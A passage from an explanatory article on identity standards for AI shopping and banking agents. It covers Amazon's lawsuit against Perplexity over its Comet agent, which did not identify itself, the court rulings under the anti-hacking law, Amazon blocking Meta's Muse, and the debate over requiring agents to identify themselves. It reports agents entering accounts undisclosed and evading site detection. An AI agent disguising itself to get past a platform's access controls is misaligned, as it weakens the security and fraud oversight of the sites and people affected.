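Several organisations are working on the gaps. A centre at NIST has started a project on identity for software and AI agents and published a concept paper. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has formed working groups on how agents authenticate and on how people delegate purchases to them. The OpenID Foundation produced the Shared Signals Framework and is developing a common way for services to check with a separate policy system whether to permit an action.

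South, writing for the foundation, worries that companies such as Microsoft and Okta will build incompatible agent identities. Current tools work best inside one organisation, where a single directory lists the staff, the agents and what each may do. The owner of the small firm has a harder problem because her bank, her accounting service and the shop where she buys paper don't share a directory.

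### Amazon's case against Perplexity

These schemes also assume that an agent's maker wants websites to recognise it. Browsers send each site a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the AI assistant in its Comet browser was active. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Amazon sued the following month. Perplexity replied that customers' login details stayed on their own computers and that Amazon cared more about "serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

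Amazon won at first. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says she barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August.

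The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so the court had to decide who was using it to gain entry. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. It was also reluctant to accept Amazon's reading of the law, because that reading might have made it a crime for customers to use the assistant.

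Smith limited the ruling to this technology and this evidence, and wrote that the outcome could change if Perplexity controlled the assistant differently. The court didn't decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. It noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers agree to.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The case still appears to be pending.

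That same weekend Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to stop it from shopping there. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, but Amazon evidently found another way to recognise it, since people who sent it to the store saw a message about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon also says Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

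### Whether agents should have to identify themselves

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's refusal to work with them. A shop also has to deal with the fraud and disputed orders that an agent may cause, and it can't investigate these properly if every agent looks like a human customer.

The opposing argument is that people choose their own software. A shop doesn't decide which browser its customers use, or whether they block advertisements or have a screen reader read the page aloud. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's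 broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Amazon has reasons besides security to turn rivals away, because it has its own shopping agents and earns money from advertisements that a rival's agent may ignore.

A website can identify an agent without blocking it, but identification makes blocking easy, which is probably why Cloudflare stopped Manus in the FP-Agent experiment. If websites block agents that identify themselves and let disguised ones through, developers have little reason to make their agents identifiable, and users lose the limits and records that delegation could give them.

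Banks face the same choice with more at stake, and some already block agents or give them read-only access, according to Breckenridge and colleagues. Read-only access is a sensible way to limit an agent's authority, but a bank can impose it only on agents it recognises, and an agent working undetected in its owner's session still has all the owner's permissions.

Banks had a similar dispute earlier with budgeting apps, which used to collect customers' passwords and log in as them. European payment rules settled it by requiring companies that read accounts or start payments for customers to register with a regulator or get a licence, and to identify themselves to the bank. The bank must let them in unless it has a justified reason to refuse, such as suspected fraud. The rules also treat reading an account and starting a payment as separate services. They cover only payment accounts, and it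 isn't clear how they would apply to a general-purpose agent that clicks through a bank's website on its user's computer.
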